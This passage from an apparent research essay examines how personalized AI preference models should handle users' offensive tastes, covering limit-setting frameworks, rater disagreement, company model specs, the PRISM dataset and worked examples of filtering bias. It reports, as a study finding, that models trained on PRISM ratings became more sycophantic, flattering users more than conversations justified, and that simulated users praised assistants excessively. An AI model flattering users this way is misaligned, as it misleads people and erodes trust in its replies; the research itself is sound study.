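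They think a user may reasonably want a rude or sarcastic model, but that letting him create a racist or extremist one risks serious harm. They admit, though, that they have no full set of principles for deciding which restrictions belong in which tier. This gap affects the most dangerous of the five cases, praise of self-harm. It isn't among their Tier One examples, so wherever no law forbids it, each company may choose whether to refuse it. They place hate speech in Tier One where it already violates the law, so in countries that permit racist jokes, each company decides whether to allow them.

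Gârbacea draws the line according to whom a behavior affects. In her table, a system may clearly personalize style, tone, length, format, technical level and language register, because these mainly affect the user. Personalization that involves value-laden topics, sensitive content, vulnerable people or emotionally charged situations requires safeguards, namely transparency, user control and a way to contest what the system has learned. The system must handle factual accuracy, safety-critical information, misinformation and content that harms third parties the same way for every user, whatever that user wants.

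Her table and her text are inconsistent on self-harm. The table reserves universal treatment for behaviors with external effects and names harm to third parties. Read strictly, it would let a system adapt, with safeguards, to a user's wish for praise of self-harm. The paragraph introducing the table extends the universal category to content that could harm "users or third parties", which would rule out that praise. She surely intended the second reading, but it gives up the simple principle that universal limits apply only to behaviors with external effects. Once harm to the user can trigger a universal limit, somebody has to decide how much harm is enough, or the limit will also cover a request for help planning a solo climb.

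| Case | The five questions | Three tiers | Gârbacea's categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profanity | Learn it; use it in replies to the user | User decides, unless a company objects | May be personalized, as tone |
| Dark humor | Learn it; suspend it at signs of distress | Company or user, with no guidance on which | Unclear whether it is tone or sensitive content |
| Explicit fiction between adults | Write it for adults on request | Each company decides | Probably allowed with safeguards |
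| Racist jokes | Refuse, except satire of racists | Illegal in some places; elsewhere each company decides | Universal refusal if they harm third parties; otherwise safeguards |
| Praise of self-harm | Refuse, except in genuine fiction | Each company decides, unless a law forbids it | Table suggests safeguards; text suggests refusal |

The frameworks handle profanity easily but leave the other four cases to someone's judgement. The five questions also leave racist jokes to judgement, because the result depends on how much weight a designer gives to harm that spreads through retelling. Answering them does at least require the designer to state that judgement.

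### Three kinds of pluralism

Researchers in pluralistic alignment, who want AI systems to serve people with differing values instead of one average user, have their own terms for these limits. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) defines three ways a model can be pluralistic, and each needs a boundary in a different place.

An Overton pluralistic model gives the whole range of reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the "Overton window" in politics, the range of ideas the public considers acceptable at a given time. If $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of question-and-answer pairs that count as reasonable, the window for a question $x$ is

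$$W(x) = \{\,y : (x,y)\in\mathcal{R}\,\}$$

and the model should present everything in it. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it or if significant parts of the population would agree with it, and they allow further restrictions imposed from above, for safety for example. Whoever defines $\mathcal{R}$ therefore draws the line. If the definition is too generous, the model presents a fringe view as one side of a live debate. *Modular Pluralism*, by Feng and others, produces such answers by combining several community-specific models with another that summarizes them, and *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains one small model to do it directly. Neither technique removes the need to decide what is reasonable.

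A steerable pluralistic model takes a permitted attribute, such as a culture, a school of thought or a particular value, and gives a reply that faithfully reflects it. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classes personalization as this kind of pluralism, with the individual user's values as the attribute. Designers can therefore exclude a taste by leaving it out of the permitted attributes. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that designers may want to leave out hate speech, but acknowledge that choosing which attributes to permit can be as subjective or arbitrary as deciding what is reasonable.

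This limit is harder to apply to personalized preference models than the definition suggests. The definition relies on named attributes that a designer can remove from a list, but a user embedding has no entry marked "hate speech", so the designer has to test which replies it leads the model to score highly.

A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population $G$ would:

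$$P_{\mathcal{M}}(y\mid x) = P_G(y\mid x)$$

Reproducing tastes in proportion to how common they are is useful for simulating a survey, for example to study how widespread a cruel taste is. It is a poor rule for an assistant, because if one person in ten prefers the cruel joke, the assistant would tell it one time in ten, even to people who would hate it. Sorensen and colleagues recognize that a harmful opinion would appear often if it were common, and suggest also limiting answers to a reasonable range.

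They also found that ordinary alignment training narrows the range of answers without any explicit rule. They compared language models' answers to international survey questions, before and after this training, with people's answers, using a distance that is zero when two distributions are identical. For the seven-billion-parameter Gemma model, the distance from US respondents rose from 0.36 to 0.52. The distance also rose in every other comparison except GPT-3 on a personality test. The questions weren't about offensive content, so this is only indirect evidence about tastes.

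### Whose offense counts

People disagree along social lines about what is offensive, which makes it harder to settle whether a reply "only offends." Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked people to rate the toxicity of posts and also measured the raters' own beliefs. Raters who were more conservative, or who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic and more likely to rate posts written in African American English as toxic. The choice of raters can therefore affect which insults a filter misses and whose ordinary speech it removes.

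Few people may be making these judgements. Kirk and colleagues point out that five contractors supplied half the data for OpenAI's WebGPT, and about 20 workers supplied 80% of the data for one of Anthropic's training efforts. Gârbacea cites evidence that models mispredict the preferences of minority raters even when they predict the majority's well.

A list of forbidden words can exclude harmless text along with offensive text, even if it seems to avoid dependence on raters. When Google built C4, a large collection of web text for training language models, it discarded every page containing any word on a list of obscene and otherwise "bad" words. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) found in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* that this removed a disproportionate amount of text by and about minorities. A pornographic site and a support group for gay teenagers share some vocabulary, so a word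 list can exclude both. The same rule applied to preference data would delete comparisons in which a gay user chose a reply that spoke plainly about his life.

A designer can reduce this damage by basing exclusions on what a reply does. A rule against demeaning people for their race is harder to apply than a word list, but it separates a slur thrown at someone from the same word in a song, a quotation or a friend's greeting. Reviewers from the groups concerned should check a sample of what the rule deletes, and the designer should compare wrongful deletion rates across groups.

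Reviewers will still disagree, and the designer has to combine their views somehow. Sorensen and colleagues propose treating raters as a jury, with a separate model of each juror's judgement and an explicit formula for combining them. One family of formulas turns the jurors' scores $j_1,\dots,j_n$ into a combined score $w$ that satisfies

$$w^{1-\alpha} = \frac{j_1^{1-\alpha} + \dots + j_n^{1-\alpha}}{n}$$

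except at $\alpha=1$, where $w$ is the geometric mean. Raising $\alpha$ gives more weight to the least satisfied juror. Suppose ten jurors score how acceptable a joke is. Nine give it 8, and the one juror who belongs to the group it mocks gives it 1. All ten give a blander joke 6.

| Formula | Joke about the group | Blander joke |
|---|---|---|
| Average ($\alpha=0$) | 7.3 | 6 |
| Geometric mean ($\alpha=1$) | 6.5 | 6 |
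| Harmonic mean ($\alpha=2$) | 4.7 | 6 |
| Lowest score ($\alpha=\infty$) | 1 | 6 |

The jurors' opinions are the same in every row, and the choice of $\alpha$ decides whether the objection prevails. A very high $\alpha$ would let any single juror, including one who finds all profanity intolerable, veto almost anything. A designer could reasonably set it high for jokes about groups and low for swearing, because the juror whose group is mocked has something at stake that the other nine don't. The method assumes that one juror's 6 means the same as another's, which Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge may be false.

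*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends that developers state whose judgements define success, whether a whole population's, a country's or a subgroup's. This would be useful in the documentation of any exclusion rule, since "offensive according to American crowdworkers" is more accurate than "offensive".

### Who sets the limits now

Legislators mostly decide what is legal, and the law differs from place to place. US constitutional law protects most racist jokes from punishment, while in Germany some could amount to the crime of incitement to hatred. In Britain, the Online Safety Act 2023 made it an offense to encourage someone else's serious self-harm. A company that operates in all three countries must vary its limits by location or apply the strictest rule everywhere.

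Recent amendments to the EU's AI Act ban AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). An image generator that had learned a user's taste for fake nude pictures of his classmates could not lawfully produce them. The ban on intimate imagery concerns pictures, so it does not affect written fiction about invented adults.

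Companies decide most of what remains. OpenAI publishes its rules for how its models should behave in the *Model Spec* (2025), which it revises every few months, most recently in August 2026. Each rule has an authority level, which OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list from highest to lowest as root, system, developer, user and guideline. Users can't override rules at the top two levels, which mainly prohibit conduct that could contribute to catastrophe or direct physical harm, break the law or undermine the order of authority. The lower levels hold defaults that a user can change.

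OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of default. Guideline-level defaults, such as tone, may shift in response to hints. User-level defaults, such as truthfulness and objectivity, change only when the user gives an explicit instruction, so that the change stays visible. A personalized preference model works entirely by inference, so on this logic it may adjust its tone for a user but not the more protected defaults. In OpenAI's example, a user asks the assistant to roast him, and the assistant should generally comply despite a lower-authority rule against abuse. Because he asked, this case differs from one in which a system notices that he laughs at insults and begins to insult him.

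The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* that the February 2025 revision loosened OpenAI's rules on sexual content. The revision prohibited sexual content involving minors outright but treated erotica and gore as sensitive content that could be appropriate in some contexts. The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown up mode* reported plans for a setting that would allow more adult material. OpenAI tightened its rules for teenagers in December 2025. *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* puts their safety first even when it conflicts with other goals, and the accompanying rules have the assistant refuse sexualized or violent immersive roleplay and any participation in self-harm. The assistant's response to a request for explicit fiction about adults therefore depends on the user's age, which OpenAI has to know or estimate.

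Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 that makes a similar division but relies more on the model's judgement. Nobody can lift a short list of constraints, which includes a ban on generating child sexual abuse material. Users can ask for crude language or harsh feedback. They can also ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help when they discuss personal struggles, if there are no signs of risk. Applying the five questions to dark humor led to a similar condition, with the preference holding until the user seems to be in danger.

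Both documents describe how a model should behave but not what a preference model may learn. OpenAI says the Spec deliberately avoids details of training because methods may change while the intended behavior stays the same. It also says the Spec covers only the model, while the product includes memory, monitoring and other layers. A reader can therefore find out that the assistant should refuse to praise self-harm, but not whether the company deletes choices that favor such praise from its data or keeps and overrides them.

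The public has had a small part in this. In 2025 OpenAI surveyed more than a thousand people around the world on how its models should behave, an exercise it called collective alignment, and in September it clarified some of the Spec's language in response. Anyone at the company may propose a change, and staff from many departments approve the final text. Public consultation of this kind can catch rules that most people find absurd, but it is much weaker on contested offense. In a representative sample of a thousand, a group that makes up 1% of the population has about ten members, too few to show what the group thinks, let alone outvote anyone. A company that wants the group's judgement on jokes about it would have to recruit members deliberately, as Sorensen and colleagues suggest in describing juries built to amplify particular perspectives.

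## Collecting the data: what PRISM and other datasets asked for, kept and never saw

Companies rarely publish the data their preference models learn from, but academic researchers often do, so outsiders can check which tastes the researchers invited, which they kept in the data and which had no chance to appear. PRISM is especially useful because every rating is linked to the ID of the person who gave it. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) explains the decisions behind it. Hannah Rose Kirk was also the first author of the three-tier framework, which limits what a personalized system may do, but she and her colleagues set almost no limits on what PRISM's participants could say they liked.

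### What PRISM asked for

For a month from 22 November 2023, adults recruited through Prolific, a website for paid studies, answered a survey and then talked to language models. The two parts took about 70 minutes and paid £9 an hour. Of the 1,500 people who completed the survey, 1,396 went on to the conversations.

PRISM's survey asked participants to describe how an AI system should behave and what they did not want from it, and to rate the importance of various qualities. Safety averaged 80 out of 100, compared with 89 for both helpfulness and factual accuracy, and participants disagreed much more about safety. Kirk and colleagues believe PRISM was the first dataset to link a detailed survey of this kind to people's ratings of actual replies. A designer needs both kinds of data to notice someone like the woman who, at midnight, picks replies that praise her for skipping meals and disowns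 those choices in the morning.

Each participant was to complete six conversations, two of each of three types. In unguided conversations, they could talk about anything. In values-guided ones, they chose something important to them, such as religion or family. In controversy-guided ones, they raised something that people in their community, culture or country disagreed about. Unguided conversations tended to be about recipes and travel, and controversy-guided ones about abortion, gender identity and the Israel–Palestine conflict.

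These instructions affect which tastes can appear, because someone who enjoys contempt for immigrants has no occasion to show it while asking for a soup recipe. But people can raise a controversial topic without requesting anything offensive. Prompts averaged 13 words, and people asked for the model's opinion more often than they gave their own. A refugee campaigner and a bigot could both ask what the model thinks about immigration, and only their ratings would distinguish them.

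In the opening turn, up to four models from a pool of 21 answered the prompt, and the participant rated each reply by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The system recorded the position as a number from 1 to 100 but did not show it, so that people would not anchor on their earlier scores. Ratings capture how strongly someone prefers one reply to another, which a simple choice does not. If Daniel gives the joke about the bride 90, a dataset of choices records only that he preferred it to the pun, whether he gave the pun 85 or 10.

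Slider ratings are noisy, and PRISM allows a rough check on how noisy. In 44 cases, one person rated an identical reply to the same prompt more than once, and the scores differed by about 6 points on average. In 40 cases, different people rated an identical reply, and the highest and lowest scores were about 35 points apart. When three people asked whether God exists and a model answered "yes", they gave it 71, 17 and 17. The cases are few, many are greetings, and some people score more harshly than others, but carelessness alone doesn't explain why scores differed so much more between people.

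Kirk and colleagues gave raters no guidelines on what makes a good reply. In many other projects, a technology company specifies what counts as a good answer. Doing so would defeat the purpose of a personalized model. If a rater who enjoys insults marks them down as instructed, the dataset records the company's standard under that rater's ID. Nobody who sees only the finished ratings can tell that the rater's own taste was left out.

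The 21 models differed in their safeguards. Nine were openly available, and the researchers reached the other twelve through companies' services. The researchers told the models to converse and to keep answers to about 50 words, and deliberately didn't ask them to be ethical or helpful. They couldn't rule out that companies had added hidden instructions.

### What PRISM kept

The researchers ran every text through OpenAI's moderation classifier, which flags content such as hate, harassment, violence, self-harm and sexual material. They published the flags as metadata and removed no conversations, so that others could study how models respond to difficult requests and how different people react to safety measures. The terms of use make anyone who trains a model on the data responsible for filtering it.

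This arrangement keeps the decision reversible. A researcher studying disagreement can use everything, while a company making a homework helper can drop whatever the classifier flagged. But the terms don't specify a particular filter, and PRISM's creators can do little to check whether a developer applied one.

The classifier flagged very little. The paper's main text gives the share as 0.06%, but a table in the appendix lists 634 flagged texts out of 106,554, which is 0.6%. Of those, 454 were participants' prompts and only 162 were models' replies. Kirk and colleagues warn that the classifier may miss a lot, so even the larger figure may be too low.

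A preference model learns by comparing replies, so the 162 flagged replies matter most, and there is only about one for every nine participants. Most people in PRISM never saw a reply that the classifier flagged, so we can't tell from their ratings whether they would have liked one. Their own rude prompts are a poor substitute, because the model takes the prompt as given and scores only the replies.

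Some harmful preferences pass through moderation because the replies contain no objectionable words. For *PRISM-X* (2026), Kirk, Leqi and colleagues re-recruited 530 of PRISM's original participants in 2025. They had trained a small language model on PRISM's ratings in two ways, once on everyone's ratings together and once with Li and colleagues' method, which gives each user an embedding. The participants, who didn't know which model was which, preferred both to the version without this training.

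The trained models were also more sycophantic, meaning that they agreed and flattered more than the conversation justified. Another language model scored them half a point higher for this on a ten-point scale. Participants' ratings were about 2 points out of 100 higher for each extra point of sycophancy, after allowing for length and several other traits. The experiment didn't measure long-term effects, but the paper cites evidence that sycophancy makes people behave less considerately toward others. If it does, a liking for flattery is a harmful preference that PRISM recorded and no moderation flag would have caught.

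In the original paper, Kirk and colleagues ask whether there are limits to "legitimate" human feedback. They describe two ways a preference might fail to be legitimate. It may work against the person's own interests, as when people want a model to seem human despite evidence that this can harm them. Or it may conflict with other people's interests, as when some participants want an "anti-woke" model that argues and others want a neutral one. The five questions also separate harm to the user from harm to others, but these examples are far milder than praise of self-harm. Many people would deny that an argumentative assistant harms anyone.

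The paper leaves open which preferences are legitimate and recommends being transparent about how individuals disagree before combining their preferences. That is sensible for a research dataset. To settle legitimacy beforehand, the researchers would have had to list opinions that participants could not express, and people who held those opinions could not have contested the list in the data.

### What a low score for a refusal means

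People who want harmful replies may give refusals low scores, so their ratings could indirectly reveal objectionable tastes even when no model complies. In a regression on about 30,000 opening replies, refusals scored about 9 points lower than other replies, after controlling for length, formatting and stock phrases such as "As an AI".

The evidence from people's choices is weaker. In the 9% of conversations where at least one model refused, people chose a model that had not refused 73% of the time, which is close to the 75% expected from random choice if one of four replies is a refusal. The regression and the choice data could both be correct if refusals cluster on difficult prompts, where the other replies also score badly, because the regression doesn't compare replies to the same prompt. It also explains only about 6% of the variation in scores.

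Even a strong dislike of refusals would be poor evidence of an offensive taste. One participant asked how to get someone to like you romantically, and two versions of Claude apologized and said they should not give advice about manipulating or deceiving others. The participant rated both responses 6. A preference model trained on such ratings can learn that this person dislikes refusals. It can learn whether he also objects to necessary refusals only if the data include enough of them.

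Participants' comments are ambiguous in the same way. When asked what else they wanted from a language model, some complained of censorship, and one wrote, "I don't want to feel the devs judging me through their narc AI". That could have come from someone tired of lectures about alcohol in cocktail recipes or from someone who wanted help harassing a former girlfriend.

### Tastes that nobody could express

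PRISM could only record preferences among responses that its models produced. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that these models were already tuned to particular norms, which kept the researchers from observing some groups' preferences over a wider range of behavior. The models seldom wrote cruel jokes, for example, so PRISM has few ratings of them, even though nobody deleted any. Developers at other companies had largely excluded this taste from the data before the researchers began.

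Near-identical replies hide a taste for the same reason that absent ones do. Suppose Daniel and another user, Maya, both value wit equally. Daniel's score adds 0.8 for each unit of cruelty, while Maya's subtracts 2. For user $u$, the difference between the scores of replies $a$ and $b$ is

$$r(a,u)-r(b,u) = (\text{wit}_a-\text{wit}_b) + w_u\,(\text{cruelty}_a-\text{cruelty}_b)$$

where $w_u$ is the user's weight on cruelty. If two replies are equally cruel, the last term is zero whatever $w_u$ is, and the comparison carries no information about it. The Bradley–Terry formula gives these chances that each of them picks the first reply:

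| Pair | Difference in wit | Difference in cruelty | Daniel | Maya |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absurd joke or pun | 0.5 | 0 | 62% | 62% |
| Slightly sharper joke or pun | 0.5 | 0.1 | 64% | 57% |
| Joke about the bride or absurd joke | −0.1 | 2.0 | 82% | 2% |

One or two comparisons like the last would tell Daniel and Maya apart. Over 36 comparisons like the middle one, Daniel would pick the sharper joke about 23 times and Maya about 21, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A PRISM participant supplied roughly 36 comparisons in opening turns, since most people had about six conversations and the four replies that opened each one make six pairs. Real replies also differ in length, tone and accuracy, which makes a small difference in cruelty even harder to detect.

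Much of PRISM resembles the middle row. After the opening turn, the participant's highest-rated model continued the conversation and offered two versions of each reply. These versions were more alike than replies from different models, and participants gave them closer scores. Ratings of these versions make up about 56% of the total.

*Community Alignment*, a dataset that Meta released in 2025, aims to correct this weakness. Its accompanying paper, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), argues that certain preferences cannot be learned from data collected with existing practices. Different models tend to give much the same answers, which is the "monoculture" of the title, so the paper proposes showing people candidate replies that differ more from one another. Kirk and colleagues put the dataset's size at 233,000 comparisons, from representative samples in five countries.

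The paper doesn't recommend steering systems toward "any and all preferences", and it calls personalization within bounds an important consideration. It describes the ability to represent diverse preferences as an intermediate step. This comes close to the argument for faithful representation, because it separates what a model can represent from what a system should pursue. But the paper aims to bring more voices into alignment, and a data collector can offer a wider choice of replies on religion or politics without writing abusive ones.

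The results of *PRISM-X* are consistent with limited variety in the data but don't prove it. When participants chose among opening replies from four models, they picked the individually trained one 32% of the time and the one trained on pooled ratings 28%. So learning each person's taste added little beyond learning the group's. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people may share most of their preferences, or that returning participants discussed the same topics in the same style, which would let the pooled model suit them. Similar candidate replies could also have contributed, since a model can learn little about individual taste from choices between them.

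PRISM may also have recorded some tastes that people didn't have. A participant's top rating decided which model they would talk to next, and they had to continue for at least one more turn. Kirk and colleagues can't rule out that some people chose a "bad" model because an offensive one was more interesting to talk to, or because they wanted to talk it out of its restrictions. *PRISM-X* removed this incentive by letting people continue with all four models at once.

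Asking people for their reasons helps to separate curiosity from liking. After each conversation, PRISM's participants rated how much qualities such as accuracy, creativity and safety had influenced their choice of model. These ratings come closer to the fuller information that Goodin thought necessary before discounting a preference. For most qualities, how well a model performed on that quality was closely linked to how much it influenced the choice. The link was much weaker for safety, so Kirk and colleagues infer that being safer may do little to get a model chosen.

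The people in the sample also limit which tastes can appear. PRISM's participants were adult, English-speaking crowdworkers, disproportionately white, Western and educated, so the dataset contains no choices by minors. *PRISM-X*, by Kirk and colleagues, cites a finding by Movva and others that Reddit users prefer informal replies while PRISM participants prefer formal ones. A developer who relied on PRISM alone would probably underestimate the demand for crude humor.

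Average satisfaction can hide the harm a narrow sample does to some groups. PRISM simulated letting 100 Americans choose a single model for everybody. When all 100 were white, the population's average satisfaction was at least as high as when they were representative, but people who weren't white were worse off. The experiment covered whole models, not offensive replies, but a collector who judges a sample only by average satisfaction would miss the same kind of loss with such replies.

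### Moderated, unmoderated and simulated data

Other collectors have handled offensive material differently. OpenAssistant Conversations, a volunteer-built dataset that the PRISM paper calls OpenConvos, was moderated before release. LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, two large collections of people's conversations with chatbots, include toxic conversations so that researchers could study safety.

Moderating a dataset before release spares later users from reading abuse, but they can't restore what the moderators removed. Keeping everything avoids this loss and preserves requests that people make when no researcher has set them a task. But Kirk and colleagues point out that WildChat, one of the unmoderated collections, lacks stable user identifiers or detailed information about users, as do several other conversational datasets. A developer can find people there who coaxed insults out of a chatbot,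 but can't reliably follow one of them over months to learn whether he likes insults or was testing the software. PRISM identifies its users but contains very few offensive replies, so neither kind of dataset helps much in finding out which individuals have offensive tastes.

Simulated users can easily supply the many comparisons that personalization methods need, without exposing people to unpleasant text or putting anyone's privacy at risk. In PERSONA, by Castricato and colleagues, a language model plays invented people whose profiles draw on US census data. PersonalLLM uses existing preference models as its users. But the models behind these simulated users have mostly learned from the same kind of safety-conscious training as the models whose replies they judge, so they seldom express a taste for cruelty unless somebody instructs them to.

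The best evidence on how well simulated users match real ones comes from *PRISM-X*, which paired its 530 human participants with simulated versions of them. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, received each person's demographic details and self-written statements and went through the same experiment. The simulated users reproduced the overall ranking of the four models but were much worse at predicting individual preferences. GPT-4o identified a person's favorite model 40% of the time when it saw that person's real conversations and 32% of the time when it held its own, compared with 25% for guessing. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favorite 69% of the time.

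The simulated users also raised different subjects from real people, preferring long-running policy debates such as remote work and universal basic income. Only humans brought up abortion, the Israel–Palestine conflict and British immigration, which Kirk and colleagues describe as topics that safety-tuned models avoid raising. The simulated users were far more alike than real people, most of all when discussing emotional wellbeing, where a harmful preference, such as a wish for encouragement to starve, would be most likely to appear.

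Simulated users were also biased judges. When they held their own conversations, they ranked the model listed first as best 45% of the time and the model listed last as best 7% of the time, although the researchers had randomized the order. In conversation, they agreed with and praised the assistant far more than humans did. A dataset built from their judgements would attribute these habits to the people they were imitating.

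*PRISM-X* measured topics and rankings, not tastes for offensive content, so it supports only an inference here. A simulated user that avoids mentioning abortion seems unlikely to express a taste for jokes about a bride's weight unprompted. A designer can prompt it to have that taste, much as Li and colleagues had GPT-4 play a user who preferred unfriendly replies. This is useful for testing whether a method can learn a taste, but an invented taste can't show how many people share it or how it fits with the rest of what they want. Kirk and colleagues add that they tested a simple form of simulation and that newer methods may do better.

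### Ask, allow, ignore or forbid

Dataset collectors can ask people about their offensive tastes, let them reveal those tastes unprompted, drop the relevant records afterward, or keep such content out of the study. Each choice has different legal consequences and different effects on consent and raters' welfare.

The gentlest way to learn people's tastes is to ask, for example, whether they want an assistant that swears or jokes about death. Nobody has to read anything upsetting, and participants know what they are disclosing. In *PRISM-X*, people rated the acceptability of personalization at 74 out of 100 when it relied on what they deliberately told a system, and at 52 when it inferred their tastes from sources such as chat history or psychological traits. Answers also seem to last, since 92% of the returning participants agreed that the description of ideal AI behavior they wrote in 2023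 still reflected their wishes. But people may understate tastes that embarrass them, and a questionnaire can't show at what point they stop finding swearing funny.

Collecting that detail requires showing people offensive replies, so rater welfare becomes the main concern. PRISM's consent form warned that models might produce harmful language and described the risk as equivalent to using a service like ChatGPT. Participants could stop at any time, but anyone who withdrew partway through a stage lost the pay for that stage. This would be a bad rule for a study that shows abuse on purpose, because distressed participants would have a financial reason to keep reading. Participants in such a study should be able to choose the categories they see and leave with full pay.

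Some replies are unsuitable even with those protections. Showing praise of starvation to people who like such praise would cause the harm being studied, so a collector should ask them what they want without showing it to them. The law also limits what a collector may commission. In Britain, for example, it is an offense to collect information useful to a terrorist without a reasonable excuse, and training a preference model may not count as one.

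PRISM allowed participants to make offensive remarks, an approach that suits tastes that arise naturally in conversation. Participants need to know that the collector will keep these remarks, link them to an ID and perhaps publish them. In PRISM's form, the researchers said they would release the data publicly under pseudonyms and gave people 14 days to withdraw. Under the published terms, people can also have their records removed on request, though nobody can recall copies that others have already downloaded. Conversations about health, sex or politics need particular care, because European data protection law treats information on these subjects as especially sensitive.

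Raters can still meet something upsetting, since the collector can't predict what a model will write. Some of what people produce may also be unlawful to keep. The classifier flagged eight of PRISM's texts as sexual content involving minors. Such flags are often mistaken, but someone with the right training and legal authority should check the texts before they are published, even in a project that otherwise removes nothing.

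**Ignore.** People talk freely, and the collector deletes objectionable records before training or release, as OpenAssistant did with its conversations. This leaves less sensitive information in circulation, and participants may consent to it more easily. Deletion doesn't protect raters, who have already read the material. The collector also holds any illegal content until then, and needs a procedure for reporting or destroying it. As with any exclusion rule, the collector should publish how many records it removed.

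Forbidding offensive prompts and candidate replies protects raters best and carries the least legal risk, and it is the only defensible choice for content that is illegal to possess. Consent is simple, though participants should know that a filter limited their options, because a company might otherwise present the ratings as a full account of what they like. Forbidding profanity or gallows humor has a serious drawback, because the preference model will treat people who love them and people who hate them alike, and the collector will have no data to reveal the mistake. A collector who takes all the candidate replies from safety-trained models has largely made this choice, even if nobody discussed it.

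## Training the preference model: what happens when a taste is dropped, hidden or kept

When training records include users choosing offensive replies, the designer of a preference model can delete those records, hide what is offensive about them, or train on them unchanged. Some ways of deleting them teach the model a taste the user doesn't have, even though deletion looks like the cautious choice. A calculation for a single user shows which ones.

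### Two hundred comparisons, worked by hand

Ruth writes short stories and asks an assistant to comment on her drafts. She compares 200 pairs of replies, and one reply in each pair is neutral. In 100 pairs, the other reply is blunt, and she picks the blunt one 50 times. In the remaining 100, the other reply is blunt and offensive ("The story drags, and only an idiot would have written it"), and she picks it 75 times.

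Give every neutral reply a score of 0. Let $b$ be Ruth's weight on bluntness and $o$ her weight on offense, so that a blunt reply scores $b$ and a blunt, offensive one scores $b+o$. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the score that best fits a set of comparisons with a neutral reply is the logarithm of wins divided by losses:

$$b = \ln\frac{50}{50} = 0, \qquad b+o = \ln\frac{75}{25} = \ln 3 \approx 1.10$$

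The full record gives a weight of 0 for bluntness and 1.10 for offense, which means Ruth doesn't care whether comments are blunt but likes insults.

The obvious way to keep the model from learning Ruth's taste for offensive replies is to delete the comparisons in which she chose one. That removes 75 records and leaves 25, in all of which the offensive reply lost. With no wins in the data, the best fit for the offensiveness weight $o$ is minus infinity, so training keeps lowering $o$ until something stops it. If the designer adds half the square of each weight to the total loss, a common way to keep weights small, $o$ settles at about −2.3. The model then gives an offensive reply a 9% chance against a neutral one, when the true figure is 75%.

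This false aversion steers the system away from insults, which a designer might welcome, but its strength depends on how often Ruth rejected them. If she had picked the offensive reply all 100 times, the filter would have deleted all 100 records and the model would have learned no aversion, so the users with the strongest taste get the least protection. The aversion can also spread to bluntness. If the model can't distinguish offensive replies from blunt ones, blunt replies win 50 of its 125 comparisons and it gives bluntness a weight of $\ln(50/75)$, or −0.41. Ruth then gets gentler comments, though she never showed any dislike of blunt ones.

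The designer could instead delete every comparison that contains an offensive reply, whichever reply won. The remaining 100 give the correct weight of 0 for bluntness but no information about offense. The penalty on large weights then keeps $o$ at 0. In a personalized model with a part that all users share, Ruth's weight for offense instead comes from other users' data and usually reflects a dislike. Either weight is a guess about how she reacts to insults.

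A designer could instead keep all 200 comparisons but hide the offense, either by leaving it off the list of attributes the model scores or by masking the insults in the text. A blunt reply wins 125 of the 200 comparisons, so the model gives bluntness a weight of $\ln(125/75)$, or 0.51. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias, in which a model attributes the effect of a hidden cause to whatever is correlated with it. Ruth will get blunt comments she doesn't particularly want, and anyone inspecting her profile will see a harmless preference that she doesn't hold.

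Real filters miss some offensive replies. Suppose the designer tries to delete every comparison with an offensive reply, but the filter misses 40 of the 100, including 30 that the offensive reply won. The offensive replies in those 40 are then treated as merely blunt. Blunt replies now appear to win 80 of 140 comparisons, so the weight on bluntness is $\ln(80/60)$, or 0.29.

| What the designer does | Comparisons left | Weight on bluntness | Weight on offense |
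|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything | 200 | 0 | 1.10 |
| Deletes only the offensive replies' wins | 125 | 0 | Falls without limit |
| Deletes every comparison with an offensive reply | 100 | 0 | Unknown |
| Keeps everything but hides the offense | 200 | 0.51 | None |
| Deletes with a filter that misses 40 | 140 | 0.29 | Unknown |

An error of 0.29 hardly matters for Ruth alone. The standard error on 140 comparisons is about 0.17, so chance could produce a weight nearly that large, and most real users supply far fewer comparisons. But chance errors raise some users' weights and lower others', while a leaky filter shifts the weight in the same direction for everyone who shares the taste. The filter's errors therefore add up in the part of the model that all users share.

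### How to filter

The first rule that follows is that the decision to delete a comparison should depend on what its replies contain, never on which one the user chose. Running a toxicity classifier on only the chosen replies is simpler, but it breaks this rule. The pipeline has to check both replies and delete the comparison if either is offensive.

The designer also has to know how much the filter misses. Keeping the flagged comparisons and showing the model the flag doesn't repair the error, because the 40 missed comparisons are still mixed in with the blunt ones and give bluntness a weight of 0.29. To measure this, reviewers can read a random sample of the comparisons the filter passed. If they find that about two in seven contain an insult, and that the insult wins three times in four, the designer can subtract the insults' contribution and recover the correct weight of 0.

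When the aim is only that a taste should not count, it matters whether the designer excludes it before or after fitting the model. Leaving offense out before fitting gives bluntness a weight of 0.51. Fitting the model with offense included gives bluntness the correct weight of 0, and the system can then add up only the permitted weights when it ranks replies. A designer who has promised to delete the offensive comparisons can't use this second method, because it needs them in the training data.

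A real preference model is a neural network that forms its own internal features from the text of each reply, rather than being given one for offense. The designer can't assume that insults and bluntness end up as separate features. The model resembles the first row of the table if they are separate and the fourth if they aren't. Research on toxic text in language models bears on which to expect.

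### Toxic text in pretraining

Most preference models start as language models, which first learn from a large body of text in a stage called pretraining. Developers have long filtered toxic documents out of this text. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) tested the practice in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* by training 28 language models of 1.5 billion parameters each, changing one aspect of the training text at a time. To filter for toxicity, they deleted documents that scored above a threshold on the Perspective API, a classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit that estimates how likely people are to find a text insulting, profane or threatening.

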